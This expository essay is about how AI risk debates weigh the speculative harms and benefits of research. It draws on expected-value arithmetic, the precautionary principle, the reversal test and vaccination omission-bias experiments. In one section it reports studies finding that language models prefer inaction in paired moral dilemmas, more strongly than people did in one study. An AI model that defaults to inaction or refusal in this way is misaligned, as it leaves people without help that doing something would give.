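# Why possible harms of research are weighed differently from possible benefits in AI risk debates

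## The question, and what equal treatment of harms and benefits would look like

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) can raise or lower the probability of an AI catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. A method for detecting dangerous behaviour in a model may prevent a disaster, but it may also make models more useful, attract investment and leave less time to prepare. These effects are speculative, meaning that each rests on a chain of reasoning and nobody has observed or measured it. Researchers, funders and governments still have to decide which projects to start, publish or stop, and they rarely treat possible harms and benefits alike. Some demand far more evidence for a benefit than for a harm. Others count the lives lost to each year of delay while discounting the chance of catastrophe.

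*The Expertise Problem* (2022) is a small example of research with both possible harms and possible benefits. It is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, and focuses on feedback from people with specialised knowledge. In an appendix, the researchers wrote that they hoped better feedback would improve AI performance on tasks that are hard to specify, including alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They also acknowledged that the same improvement might make leading systems more capable and so hasten existential risk.

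*Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on reading and steering a neural network's internal representations, has a similar appendix. The expected benefit is more transparency and control. The possible harm is less direct. People might worry less about models that hide their real aims, and developers or countries might then race harder.

### The equal-weight comparison

Suppose a project of this sort has a 20 percent chance of lowering the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points and a 10 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. Otherwise it changes nothing. The expected reduction is 0.20 × 0.001, or 0.0002 points, and the expected increase is 0.10 × 0.001, or 0.0001 points. On balance, the project lowers the probability by 0.0001 points, or one in a million.

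This is the equal-weight comparison: multiply each harm and each benefit by its probability, and add them up by the same rules. An unequal weighting adds one more number, a weight *w* on the harm:

net reduction = (chance of benefit × size of benefit) − *w* × (chance of harm × size of harm)

With *w* = 1 the project is worth doing. With *w* = 2 the weighted harm doubles to 0.0002 points and the net effect is zero. With *w* = 3 the net effect is minus 0.0001 points, so a person who uses that weight will reject a project that, by their own estimates, makes catastrophe less likely. The break-even weight is the ratio of expected benefit to expected harm, which is two here.

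The figures are invented, and real ones would be little better than guesses, but equal weighting does not require precise estimates. Someone who thinks the chance of harm is somewhere between 5 and 25 percent can average over that range, as long as they treat their uncertainty about the benefit the same way.

Harms and benefits must both be measured against what would have happened without the project. If another group would have published the same method six months later, the project brings both the safety benefit and any gain in capability forward by six months. A researcher can easily apply this reasoning to only one side, excusing the harm because someone else would have done the work anyway while claiming the full benefit.

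The harm in such cases usually comes from a side effect of safety research, which can also make AI more powerful or more useful. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call this a "capabilities externality" and illustrate it with three models. Model B scores higher than Model A on a safety measure but has the same general ability, while Model C improves on Model A in both. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers report both how much a method improves the safety measure and how much it improves something that tracks general ability, such as accuracy on the image-recognition test ImageNet. For anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs unlike those a model has seen before, they found that the safety score tends to rise with accuracy but that some methods improve it separately.

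Hendrycks and Mazeika regard greater ability as mixed in its effects, since a more intelligent model can avoid more failures but can also do more damage. Whether a capabilities side effect is harmful on balance therefore depends on how it changes the probability of catastrophe, which someone still has to estimate. Their more cautious advice is nevertheless that safety researchers should try to avoid capabilities side effects altogether. Their reasoning is largely counterfactual. Many others are already advancing general capabilities, so a safety researcher adds most by doing what would not happen by default. This is sensible advice for choosing between two projects, but using it to reject a project outright would treat an effect of unknown sign as a harm.

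### When the size of the catastrophe matters

When a project's possible harm and benefit are both changes in the probability of the same catastrophe, the size of the catastrophe favours neither side. If the badness of the catastrophe is *L*, the expected benefit of the project above is 0.0002 points times *L*, and the expected harm is 0.0001 points times *L*. Making *L* a thousand times larger makes the project a thousand times more important, but the benefit is still twice the harm. People often defend extra caution by arguing that a small chance of contributing to the end of humanity should weigh more than an ordinary benefit. That argument fails for this project because its benefit is a lower chance of the same outcome.

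Ordinary risk aversion does not support the argument either. A cautious investor prefers a sure 50 dollars to an even chance of 100 because the second 50 dollars is worth less to them than the first. Here the only final outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, so there is no middle amount for a cautious person to prefer. A 20 percent chance of cutting the risk by 0.001 points is a cut of 0.0002 points.

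When the possible benefit is something other than safety, the comparison depends mostly on how bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose research with no safety benefit has the same 10 percent chance of raising the risk by 0.001 percentage points, but might also lead to new medicines. The expected harm is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, or 8,000 expected deaths if we count only the roughly 8 billion people alive now. To outweigh that harm, the expected number of lives saved by the medicines would have to exceed 8,000. If we also counted future generations, the number would have to be far higher.

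Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, worked through a comparison of this kind with an economic model. Adopting advanced AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year and carries a one-time probability that everybody dies. A planner should adopt the technology as long as that probability stays below a cutoff:

cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI, if humanity survives)

The cutoff depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer. If it loses value slowly, the cutoff is about 35 percent. If it loses value more sharply, as economists commonly assume, faster growth alone justifies a risk of only 4.9 percent. Under the same assumption, the cutoff rises to 29 percent if AI also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones explains the increase by noting that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units",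 whereas consumption must first be converted into the value of life.

The model leaves out spending on safety that would lower the risk itself. Its results therefore apply to AI as a source of wealth and health, and they don't show whether a safety project with a capabilities side effect is worth doing. Many real projects may both reduce and increase the risk while also making useful products. If the product benefits are counted separately, the size of the stakes cancels out when the reduction in risk is compared with the increase.

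### Four places where unequal weight can enter

A person may value outcomes unequally, counting a bad result for more than a good result of the same size. Psychologists call this tendency loss aversion. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) recounts an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that shows how much it depends on wording. Respondents imagined a disease that threatened 600 people, and 72 percent chose to save 200 for certain rather than take a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the experimenters described the same certain option as 400 deaths, only 22 percent chose it.

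Estimates of catastrophe risk can also be worded in different ways. In the worked example, cancelling the project leaves the risk 0.0001 points higher than it could have been. One can call that a gain forgone or a loss incurred without changing anybody's chance of survival. Weight can also shift the other way, for instance when someone counts only people now alive and so treats extinction as a smaller loss.

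Demanding stronger evidence for one side than for the other can distort the sum more than doubling the harm does. If a critic leaves out the benefit as unproven but keeps the equally unproven harm, the net effect changes from a reduction of 0.0001 points to an increase of 0.0001. If an enthusiast leaves out the harm, the reduction grows to 0.0002. Both have assigned a speculative effect a probability of zero because nobody has demonstrated it.

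There can be good reasons to doubt one side in particular. Researchers are likely to be optimistic about their own methods, and *Safetywashing* (2024) found that many supposed measures of safety closely track general ability, so a larger model can look like progress on safety. It was hard to predict which measures would avoid this problem. Such findings are a reason to lower the estimated chance of benefit, perhaps from 20 percent to 12, but setting it to zero would need a much stronger argument. At 12 percent, the expected benefit of the project in the worked example would still slightly exceed the expected harm.

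**Doing and allowing.** Many people believe that causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent an equal one. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, separate two principles. The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it. The harm–benefit asymmetry holds that reasons against doing harm are also stronger than reasons for actively helping. Both are needed to explain the usual judgment about a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot, in which a driver can reach five people in time to save them from the tide only by running over somebody on the path. Most people think the driver must stop, even though driving on would actively save five.

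MacAskill and Mogensen then add chance, with an example in which you can gain a dollar by rolling a pair of enchanted dice. If the roll is below average, a life is saved; otherwise, somebody dies. On ordinary moral views you should not roll, because a chance of saving someone does not cancel a chance of killing someone. But nearly everything people do carries similar chances. Driving to the supermarket slightly changes traffic, which changes when children are conceived and therefore which people exist. Over the centuries, those people will cause some fatal accidents and prevent others. Applied consistently, the two principles seem to require everyone to do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen take this as a sign that something is wrong with the principles, at least if nothing else limits them. They think the most promising way out is to accept a demanding duty to improve the long-term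 future.

A safety researcher is in a better position than the dice player, since the estimated chance of helping is twice the chance of harming. The researcher's position also differs from that of the driver, who would sacrifice one person for five others, because an AI catastrophe threatens everybody, and a project that lowers its overall probability lowers the risk to each of the people it exposes. Some philosophers would accept that as a justification. MacAskill and Mogensen consider a defence of this type for everyday acts, that the act was in expectation no worse for anyone and better for someone, and find it unpersuasive. The question is open, but the moral case for giving harm extra weight looks weaker when the people who might be harmed are also the ones who might benefit.

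The distinction also explains why some people resist counterfactual reasoning altogether. In another of MacAskill and Mogensen's cases, an arms trader can sell weapons to a brutal dictator who would otherwise buy them from a competitor. The sale makes almost no difference to the outcome, but it still seems wrong. A researcher who declines to build a dangerous system that others will build anyway may be thinking along these lines. The refusal can be defensible as a way of not taking part, even if it doesn't reduce the risk.

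Avoiding harmful action can reflect omission bias rather than a considered moral view. People with this bias prefer a larger harm that results from not acting to a smaller harm that results from acting. Experiments on vaccination have repeatedly found this bias.

**Expected blame.** An official or researcher who values lives saved and lives lost equally may still act as if harm counted double. Other people can point to a paper that sped up a competitor, but they can seldom trace a disaster to a project that somebody cancelled three years earlier. This asymmetry in blame gives the decision-maker a personal reason for caution that the public doesn't share. Extinction would leave nobody to assign blame, so in the AI debate the pressure comes from colleagues, employers and critics well before any catastrophe.

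### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle, the best-known attempt to turn caution into a rule, is a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious possible harm before the evidence is complete. The standard weak form is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This is compatible with the equal-weight comparison because it rules out giving an unproven harm a probability of zero, and the requirement that measures be cost-effective lets governments consider what they would cost.

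The strong form of the precautionary principle moves the burden of proof. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, contrasts the Rio text with the Wingspread declaration of the late 1990s, under which whoever proposes an activity must show that it is safe. For example, a company planning a new factory would have to show that it does not endanger the surrounding land, where previously a regulator had to show that it did.

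Several proposals for AI are precautionary. The precautionary principle in international law was first applied to the environment, and later to public health and dangerous technologies. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it also covers the existential threat from AI, even though scientists disagree about whether that threat exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes conservative limits on AI development, including some research, because nobody can reliably predict when systems will acquire dangerous capabilities.

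The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the most influential objection to the strong form. Regulation has its own dangers, including the loss of benefits that the regulated activity would have brought. A rule that forbids any step until someone has shown it to be safe therefore forbids the regulation too. It forbids both action and inaction, and people fail to notice this only because they look at one set of dangers. According to Ethics Unwrapped, Sunstein suspects that loss aversion leads people to focus on the new risk and overlook the forgone benefits.

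Safety research illustrates the objection unusually clearly. A safety project might raise the probability of catastrophe, but so might cancelling it, so the strong principle forbids both. In the factory case, one could reply that damage to land is worse than lost profits, but here both choices risk the same catastrophe.

Sunstein did not conclude that precaution is useless. He proposed two narrower versions:

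- For irreversible harm, society should be willing to pay something to keep its choices open until it knows more. The justification is option value.
- For catastrophic harm, regulators should give serious attention to very bad outcomes even when they are improbable. Where nobody can assign probabilities, it can make sense to choose the course whose worst outcome is least bad, after considering what that costs.

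The catastrophic version depends on what regulators know. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, distinguishes a risk with a known probability, say 2 percent, from one with only a known range, say between 1 and 10 percent. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is the harder situation in which nobody can specify the probabilities. Much of the AI debate involves this kind of uncertainty. But comparing worst outcomes can't settle whether the safety project should go ahead, because catastrophe is the worst outcome either way. The comparison can guide a choice between an option whose worst outcome is catastrophe and one whose worst outcome is slower economic growth. The irreversible version may be more useful, for example when a researcher can publish a result later but cannot withdraw it once it is published.

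People can also be cautious without giving harms extra weight. Tomasik, in *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, argues against the popular idea of assuming the worst until proven otherwise. Suppose that after one preliminary study, pesticide A looks very likely to cause cancer and pesticide B shows no sign of it. Assuming the worst means treating both as equally dangerous and spending as much to control B as A. Assigning A a 0.9 chance of causing cancer and B a 0.4 chance is more useful, even though the figures are partly arbitrary.

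The same arithmetic supports a good deal of caution when a technology is unlike anything before it. Tomasik's example is molecular nanotechnology. If it works, humanity can have it for billions of years, so waiting gives up comparatively little of the benefit, while a disaster could last indefinitely. Going slowly therefore already has the higher expected value, and also doubling the harm would count the same reason for caution twice. He also sees a limit to caution, since people with good intentions need time to develop safety measures against others who may move faster.

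For AI, the argument supports slowing the development of dangerous systems far better than it supports stopping safety research. It assumes that waiting does little harm and leaves the danger unchanged. If capabilities keep advancing during a delay in safety research, the danger does not stay the same. People who expect AI to cure diseases soon would also dispute that waiting does little harm.

### The reversal test

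Even someone who tries to weigh both sides equally may favor the existing state of affairs without good reason. Bostrom and Ord call this status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. In one of their examples, researchers offered the same six combinations of reliability and price to two groups of electricity customers in California, one with reliable service and one with much less reliable service at lower rates. About 60 percent of the customers with reliable service preferred what they had, as did 58 percent of those with less reliable service. Under 6 percent of each group preferred the other group's arrangement.

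The reversal test is a way to detect the bias. If someone believes that increasing some quantity would make things worse, and that decreasing it would too, they must explain why the present value is better than those on either side. When a quantity can take many values, only a few are better than their neighbors, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them. If the person has no explanation, there is reason to suspect bias.

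Bostrom and Ord devised the test for the genetic enhancement of intelligence and accept that people can sometimes pass it. For example, evolution may already have tuned the quantity, as with the size of the heart relative to the body. The disruption of moving to a better value may outweigh the gain, which may be why the United States keeps its own units of measurement. A change may also risk large losses for small gains. In their view, uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. Clarke (2016) argues that the test needs modifying, that Bostrom and Ord missed one way of meeting the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they supposed.

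The test can be applied to the pace of AI research. Someone who thinks faster research would raise the risk and slower research would lower it passes immediately, as does someone who believes the opposite. Anyone who objects to both changes has to explain why, and there are respectable arguments against each. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use each generation of models for safety work. Automating research may not make up the difference. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that safety work may be harder to speed up than capabilities work because safety is harder to measure. An argument against slowing down is that less careful rivals would catch up.

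Investment, competition and the supply of chips determine the present pace of AI development, so nobody chose it to minimise risk and no process like evolution has tuned it. The threat from rivals may be a drawback of moving to a better pace. It limits how far a leader can slow down, but it does not show that a leader should not slow down at all. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers halted.

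In Gan's model, some danger accumulates with every month that an AI model of a given ability is in use, and other danger comes with each step to a stronger model, however quickly developers take it. Slowing down increases the first danger by adding months of exposure and leaves the second unchanged, so it helps only if safety research uses the extra time to make later models safer. In a scenario built on one forecasting group's judgments, the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent. A plan that puts safety research first and then repeats the same development path lowers it to 8 percent, assuming safety research is just productive enough for the plan to meet its limits on monthly risk and on delay. The present pace would be the safest only if the safety research done in a little more time reduced risk by exactly as much as the added exposure increased it, and nobody has measured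 how productive safety research is.

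## Vaccination experiments: harm from acting and harm from not acting

The weight *w* in the worked example was invented. Experiments on vaccination come closest to measuring it. When a vaccine saves some children and kills others, people can compare harm from acting with harm from not acting in the same unit, deaths.

In *Reluctance to vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people to imagine that they had a one-year-old child and lived in a state with epidemics of a dangerous flu. One child in 10 catches the flu and one in 100 of those dies, so the flu kills 10 children in every 10,000. A vaccine prevents the flu completely, but its side effects are sometimes fatal. Respondents marked every vaccine death rate, from 0 to 10 in 10,000, at which they would vaccinate their child, and every rate at which they would support a law requiring vaccination.

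A parent who cares only about the child's survival should accept a vaccine that causes up to 9 deaths for every 10 flu deaths it prevents. The 20 respondents would accept an average of 5.46 for their own child and 5.75 for the law. At about 5.5, they were in effect counting each vaccine death as 1.8 flu deaths.

Baron and Ritov (1994) wrote in *Reference points and omission bias* that the reluctant respondents had been willing to accept, on average, about 5 deaths in 10,000 from the vaccine, and that some would accept none. Someone who refuses to risk even 1 death in 10,000 to prevent 10 either gives deaths from the vaccine more than ten times the weight of deaths from the disease or ignores the disease. In a related experiment by Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Baron, a treatment carried a 15 percent chance of death and the untreated disease a 20 percent chance. In 13 percent of cases, respondents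 chose no treatment and explained that they did not want to be responsible for causing deaths. When the experimenters swapped the two risks, respondents preferred the treatment, now the more dangerous option, in only 2 percent of cases.

The two psychologists gave different impressions of how common the reluctance is. In 1990 they wrote that most of their respondents showed no bias, but a substantial minority did. In 1994 they wrote that most had answered well below 9.

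### A risk group that nobody can identify

In another version of the question, Ritov and Baron said that 100 children in every 10,000 were susceptible to the vaccine's fatal side effects, that the rest were safe, and that parents had no way to test their child. This information doesn't change the risk to an untested child. If the vaccine kills 5 children in 10,000, a susceptible child has a 5 percent chance of dying, so a child with a 1 percent chance of being susceptible still has a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying. But the highest death rate that respondents would accept fell to an average of 4.35 per 10,000. It fell to 3.21 when Ritov and Baron attributed the danger to a high level of a chemical that the body normally produces.

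The table gives the average highest death rate that respondents accepted, per 10,000 vaccinated children.

| Version of the question | Own child | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 5.46 | 5.75 |
| Unknown group susceptible to the flu | 5.46 | 6.25 |
| Unknown group susceptible to the vaccine | 4.35 | 4.63 |
| The same, with a chemical cause | 3.21 | 3.13 |
| No side effects, but the vaccine sometimes fails | 7.13 | 6.83 |

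Telling respondents that an unknown group was susceptible to the flu had no significant effect. They became more cautious when they lacked information about the harm of vaccinating, but not when they lacked the same kind of information about the harm of not vaccinating. Some may have suspected that a determined parent could get the test. Ritov and Baron therefore told 22 more people that a test now existed but worked only on newborns, so it was too late for their child. Eight of them were less willing to vaccinate than in the basic case, and one was more willing. A later experiment did not support the idea that people simply assume their own child is in the risk group.

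Ritov and Baron think that when people notice a missing fact, they want to find it before doing anything else. This habit is useful when the fact can be found, but in this case nobody could find it, so the habit only left more children exposed to the flu.

The possible harms of AI research often depend on missing facts of this kind. Suppose a safety method will do harm only if a certain competitor adopts it. The chance of adoption is 20 percent, and adoption would lead to harm half the time, so the overall chance of harm is 10 percent. If nobody can discover the competitor's plans in time, knowing that the harm depends on them is no reason for extra caution, because the 10 percent already includes that uncertainty. The experiment suggests that many people would still become more reluctant to proceed, and that an equally unknowable fact about the danger of cancelling the project would trouble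 them less. If a few weeks of enquiry would reveal the competitor's plans, waiting has option value, so the reluctance makes sense.

By the same rough arithmetic, the unknown risk group raises the weight on a vaccine death from 1.8 to 2.3, and the chemical raises it to 3.1. The safety project in the worked example had a break-even weight of two, so it would pass in the basic case and fail in the other two, even though the estimate of its overall risk has not changed. Twenty people's answers to a hypothetical question cannot establish the size of such a weight, but the change was in the same direction each time the experiment was repeated.

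### Real parents, and the dispute over bias

In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994) looked for the same reasoning behind parents' actual decisions about the pertussis (whooping cough) vaccine. By the estimate Ritov and Baron used, the vaccine of the time caused one serious, permanent neurological injury in 310,000 doses, far less damage than the disease had once done. Asch and colleagues posted 200 surveys to subscribers of a magazine that had published articles for and against the vaccine, and 103 people replied. Of these, 43 had not vaccinated their children or did not intend to. These non-vaccinators were more likely to believe that vaccinating was the more dangerous choice. They were also more likely to show omission bias on test questions (p = 0.004), even after the analysis controlled for their beliefs about the danger, so misjudging the risk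 was not the whole explanation.

Readers of a magazine that was debating the vaccine are not typical parents, and about half of those surveyed did not reply. Parents who had already refused may also have given answers that justified their decision. Still, other evidence links omission bias to behaviour. *Nudging Immunity*, which argues for vaccinating children in schools and day care by default, describes a study of adults who considered an imaginary vaccine. Those who showed more omission bias were less likely to take a real flu vaccine when it was free and convenient.

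Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, argued that earlier research had not shown that people are generally reluctant to vaccinate, or that such reluctance would be a bias. They asked 103 undergraduates and 192 other adults whether they would vaccinate when the disease and the vaccine carried balanced risks. A clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate, whereas a general preference for inaction should have led most to refuse. Further experiments found flaws in the earlier measures that could make respondents look more opposed to vaccination than they were. Few people mentioned action or inaction as such when they explained their choices. Connolly and Reb (2012), in *Towards Interactive, Internet-based Decision Aid for Vaccination Decisions*, added that nobody can call a choice biased without an agreed standard for an unbiased one.

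The lack of a standard is a serious problem for real vaccines, since parents may also care about cost, protecting other children and whether they trust the official figures. It matters less for Ritov and Baron's question, in which both risks are of the same child's death. The greater worry there is measurement, which can be partly checked using the last row of the table. When the vaccine had no side effects but sometimes failed to prevent the flu, respondents accepted 7.13 deaths. That is also below 9, so the scale may have produced some of the apparent reluctance. But the scale should have lowered the answers to both questions, and respondents still accepted fewer deaths when the vaccine caused them. On this comparison, they weighed a death the vaccine causes about 1.3 times as heavily as one it fails to prevent, which is probably a fairer estimate of omission bias than 1.8.

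### Losses and regret

Baron and Ritov offer an explanation based on loss aversion. Parents compare vaccinating with doing nothing, and they count deaths from the vaccine separately from deaths from the disease. Vaccinating then looks like a loss of some lives and a gain of others, and the loss counts for more. This fits their finding that omission bias fell sharply when they told respondents that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway, perhaps because respondents then counted all the deaths together. But loss aversion cannot explain why some people accept no vaccine risk at all, unless those people give the lives saved no weight.

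Connolly and Reb explained vaccination choices by regret instead. In their data, the regret that people expected to feel after a bad outcome predicted their choices well, leading some to vaccinate and others to refuse. Regret also favoured action in the interviews reported in *Making sense of perceptions of risk of diseases and vaccinations*. Most of the parents, whether or not they had immunised their children, said they would feel worse if a child died from a disease they could have prevented.

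Regret also depends on what people find out afterwards. In one scenario from Ritov and Baron's *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias* (1995), a decision-maker could change a production process or leave it alone. Respondents judged the change more favorably when the result was unknown than when the decision-maker learned that the forgone option would have turned out even better. A researcher who publishes a method may see what competitors do with it, but one who cancels a project seldom learns what it would have achieved. Expected regret is therefore likely to discourage research more than it discourages cancellation, apart from any blame from other people.

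Ritov and Baron replied that giving weight to regret is a kind of selfishness, because the decision-maker feels the regret while other people die. In later experiments by Connolly and Reb, parents who had decided carefully regretted a bad outcome less than those who had decided carelessly. Once respondents knew how the parents had decided, the difference in regret between acting and not acting disappeared. Recording the reasons for running or cancelling a project might similarly reduce regret at a laboratory or funder, though these experiments were about parents.

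### Replications, and a test on language models

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated one of the original experiments in a preregistered study of 313 Americans. In one story, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper. He either recommends a salad dressing that contains it or says nothing when the opponent orders that dressing. In the original experiment, 10 of 33 people judged the recommendation morally worse and nobody judged the silence worse. One objection was that people saw both endings and could compare them, so Jamison and colleagues showed each person only one.

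The effect persisted, with participants rating harmful action as more immoral than harmful inaction by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, a moderate difference, and assigning more responsibility for it by 0.40 to 0.53. They also thought the person who acted had caused the harm more directly and intended it more, so part of the moral difference may reflect a reasonable guess about motives. However, participants expected slightly more regret from the person who did nothing, which is hard to reconcile with any theory that attributes omission bias to regret over having acted.

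The evidence that people choose a worse outcome to avoid acting is weaker than the evidence that they condemn harmful acts more than harmful omissions. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. There was some sign that studies finding no effect had gone unpublished, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

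Standard moral dilemmas make it hard to tell whether someone who refuses to act is following a moral rule or just prefers inaction. Baron and Goodwin (2020), in *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, point out that the option with the better consequences usually requires action, while the option that respects a moral rule requires none. One solution is to ask about each dilemma twice, with the default reversed the second time. Suppose a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering on the road, and a friend can kill it painlessly. In one version the friend will do so only if the driver asks, and in the other the friend will do so unless the driver objects. Someone who would neither ask the friend to act nor stop them has no consistent view on whether the deer should be killed.

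Researchers have used paired questions like these to test large language models. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the team first compared four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with 285 people on 13 moral dilemmas, and that later experiments with reworded and everyday dilemmas gave the same result. The team also found the bias in a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned as a chatbot but not in the version without fine-tuning, so training models to behave as companies and users prefer may have introduced it.

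Newer results are more mixed. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, wrote 218 paired dilemmas, including the one about the deer, and selected them for being hard. Eight models chose inaction in both versions between 6 and 55 percent of the time, and within each of three model families the larger model did so less often. The rate was 18 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12 percent for Grok 4.3. But Grok also chose action in both versions 15 percent of the time, which is just as inconsistent as choosing inaction in both. Asking models to reason before answering cut the average rate of choosing inaction in both versions from 30 to 14 percent. Asking them to give a tentative answer, then argue against it, raised the rate to 40 percent. Lee and colleagues did not test people, so their results don't show whether newer models still prefer inaction more than people do.

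### When preferring omission is reasonable

Ritov and Baron accept that the distinction between acts and omissions is usually a good guide. People who do harm generally know what they are doing and may well intend it, whereas people who fail to prevent harm may not have noticed it. They object that people still use the distinction when knowledge and intention are the same for the act and the omission.

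Defenders of the doctrine of doing and allowing think that a moral difference remains even then. They argue mainly that people's lives are their own. Someone who kills one person to save five treats that person's life as a resource for the others, while someone who lets the five die does not. The doctrine also leaves people some room to live as they choose. If failing to save a stranger were as bad as killing one, spending money on a holiday instead of famine relief would be close to murder.

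Ritov and Baron give the consequentialist reply, which judges acts by their results. They argue that if you must choose between killing five people and letting ten die, all chosen at random from the same population, you should kill the five. Everyone in the population is twice as likely to die if you do nothing, so everyone would want you to act, and a principle that forbids it leads to more deaths. They add that arguments for distinguishing harm from acting and harm from not acting rely on intuitions about cases, but those intuitions are what is in dispute. A defender of the distinction can answer that the belief that only outcomes matter also rests on intuition.

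Ritov and Baron also criticise an old argument against seeding hurricanes to reduce the damage they do, which is that officials would be responsible for the damage from a seeded storm because it would fall on different people, even if the total was smaller. A consequentialist would call this a mistake. A defender of the distinction can say that the newly affected people have a real complaint, because officials made them worse off for the sake of others without their consent. A vaccinated child has no such complaint if the children who die are selected at random, since the vaccine then lowers that child's own risk of death. Both sides can therefore agree that a parent should accept a vaccine that kills 8 in 10,000 children when the disease kills 10 in 10,000.

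A duty can also make acting worse than not acting. In Jamison and colleagues' other story, a witness wants to protect the driver who caused an accident. Telling the police that the innocent driver was at fault would break her duty not to lie, but keeping quiet would not. A researcher who has promised to keep a method confidential has a similar reason not to publish it, even if the expected outcomes of publishing and not publishing are equal.

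Unreliable estimates are a further reason for restraint. People who calculate that a harmful act is justified may have made an error, especially if they already wanted to act. A firm rule against such acts gives some protection, and it works best when the result of doing nothing is well understood. In the vaccine experiments, the risks of vaccinating and of not vaccinating are both known exactly. The remedy for poor estimates is to correct those for both acting and not acting before comparing them.

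### From a vaccine to a research project

*Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* argues that the vaccine findings also apply to cognitive enhancement. For example, people may worry that drugs to improve concentration will disturb doctors' sleep, but they may give less thought to the errors that tired doctors make without the drugs. A similar argument about AI research is plausible, but a researcher's position resembles a parent's only in some respects.

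Refusing the vaccine is hard to defend because the people it might harm are also people it might protect. The same is true when the risk is human extinction, but not when the harms are smaller. If a published method helps criminals defraud pensioners this year and makes a catastrophe less likely in ten years, some of the victims will get little in return, so it is easier to justify giving the harm extra weight.

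The probabilities in these experiments do not carry over to research. Ritov and Baron's respondents knew both death rates exactly, and the overall rate stayed fixed even when the risk group was unknown. Researchers have only rough guesses about what their project will do and what will happen without it. They therefore have more reason than the parents had to look for information before acting, but also more opportunity to make the parents' mistake, because nobody will ever find most of the missing facts.

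Another difference is that a parent may choose for a child, but nobody has authorised a researcher to choose for 8 billion people. People in experiments often choose action more readily for others than for themselves, although one might expect researchers' lack of authority to make them more hesitant. Patient Care's *Making theoretical avian flu vaccine choices* reports on a study in which 2,399 people imagined a flu with a 10 percent risk of death and a vaccine with a 5 percent risk. Only 48 percent would take the vaccine themselves, but 57 percent would give it to their child, 63 percent chose it in the role of a doctor, and 73 percent chose it in the role of a medical director. Spranca and colleagues had found no such difference between roles, and none of these people were professionals making a real decision.

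Refusing is clearly the default for a parent, and sometimes for a researcher who has not yet started. It is much less clearly the default for a laboratory whose staff are already at work, because cancelling takes a decision and continuing does not. For the field as a whole, the default is for AI development to continue. Baron and Ritov report that this distinction matters in experiments, where people preferred to let things change when keeping them the same required action.

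A researcher can check for this by adapting the question about the deer to their project. Would they start the project? If it were already running and would continue unless they intervened, would they stop it? Stopping may do some harm itself, such as breaking contracts. If that doesn't explain their answers, someone who says no to both questions is expressing a preference for inaction and has not yet formed a view about the project.

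## Drug approval and driverless cars: blame for the harm that people can see

The respondents in the vaccine experiments had little reason to fear blame for their answers, but a drug regulator makes a similar choice in public. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug that turns out to be useless or dangerous (a Type I error), or it can reject or delay one that works (a Type II error). Both errors can kill people, but the public is far more likely to blame the FDA for a wrongful approval.

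FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from a free-market advocacy group, attributes the difference to what people can see. When an approved drug kills, newspapers can name some of the dead and report how the FDA failed them. When a good drug arrives late, the people who die in the meantime lie in an "invisible graveyard", because their death certificates list the disease and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to ask for another trial even when waiting kills more people than it saves.

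This blame asymmetry can exist without omission bias. It is weaker for some diseases than for others, because people with a fatal illness know they are waiting for a drug and can organise and complain. They still can't prove that a particular unapproved drug would have worked for them.

### Thalidomide and the drug lag

From the late 1950s, doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave the sedative thalidomide to pregnant women, and thousands of babies were born with severely malformed limbs as a result. The United States had few cases because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up the application while she waited for better evidence of safety. President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962. Officials rarely get such credit for refusing something, but Kelsey did because other countries had sold the drug, so people could see what she had prevented.

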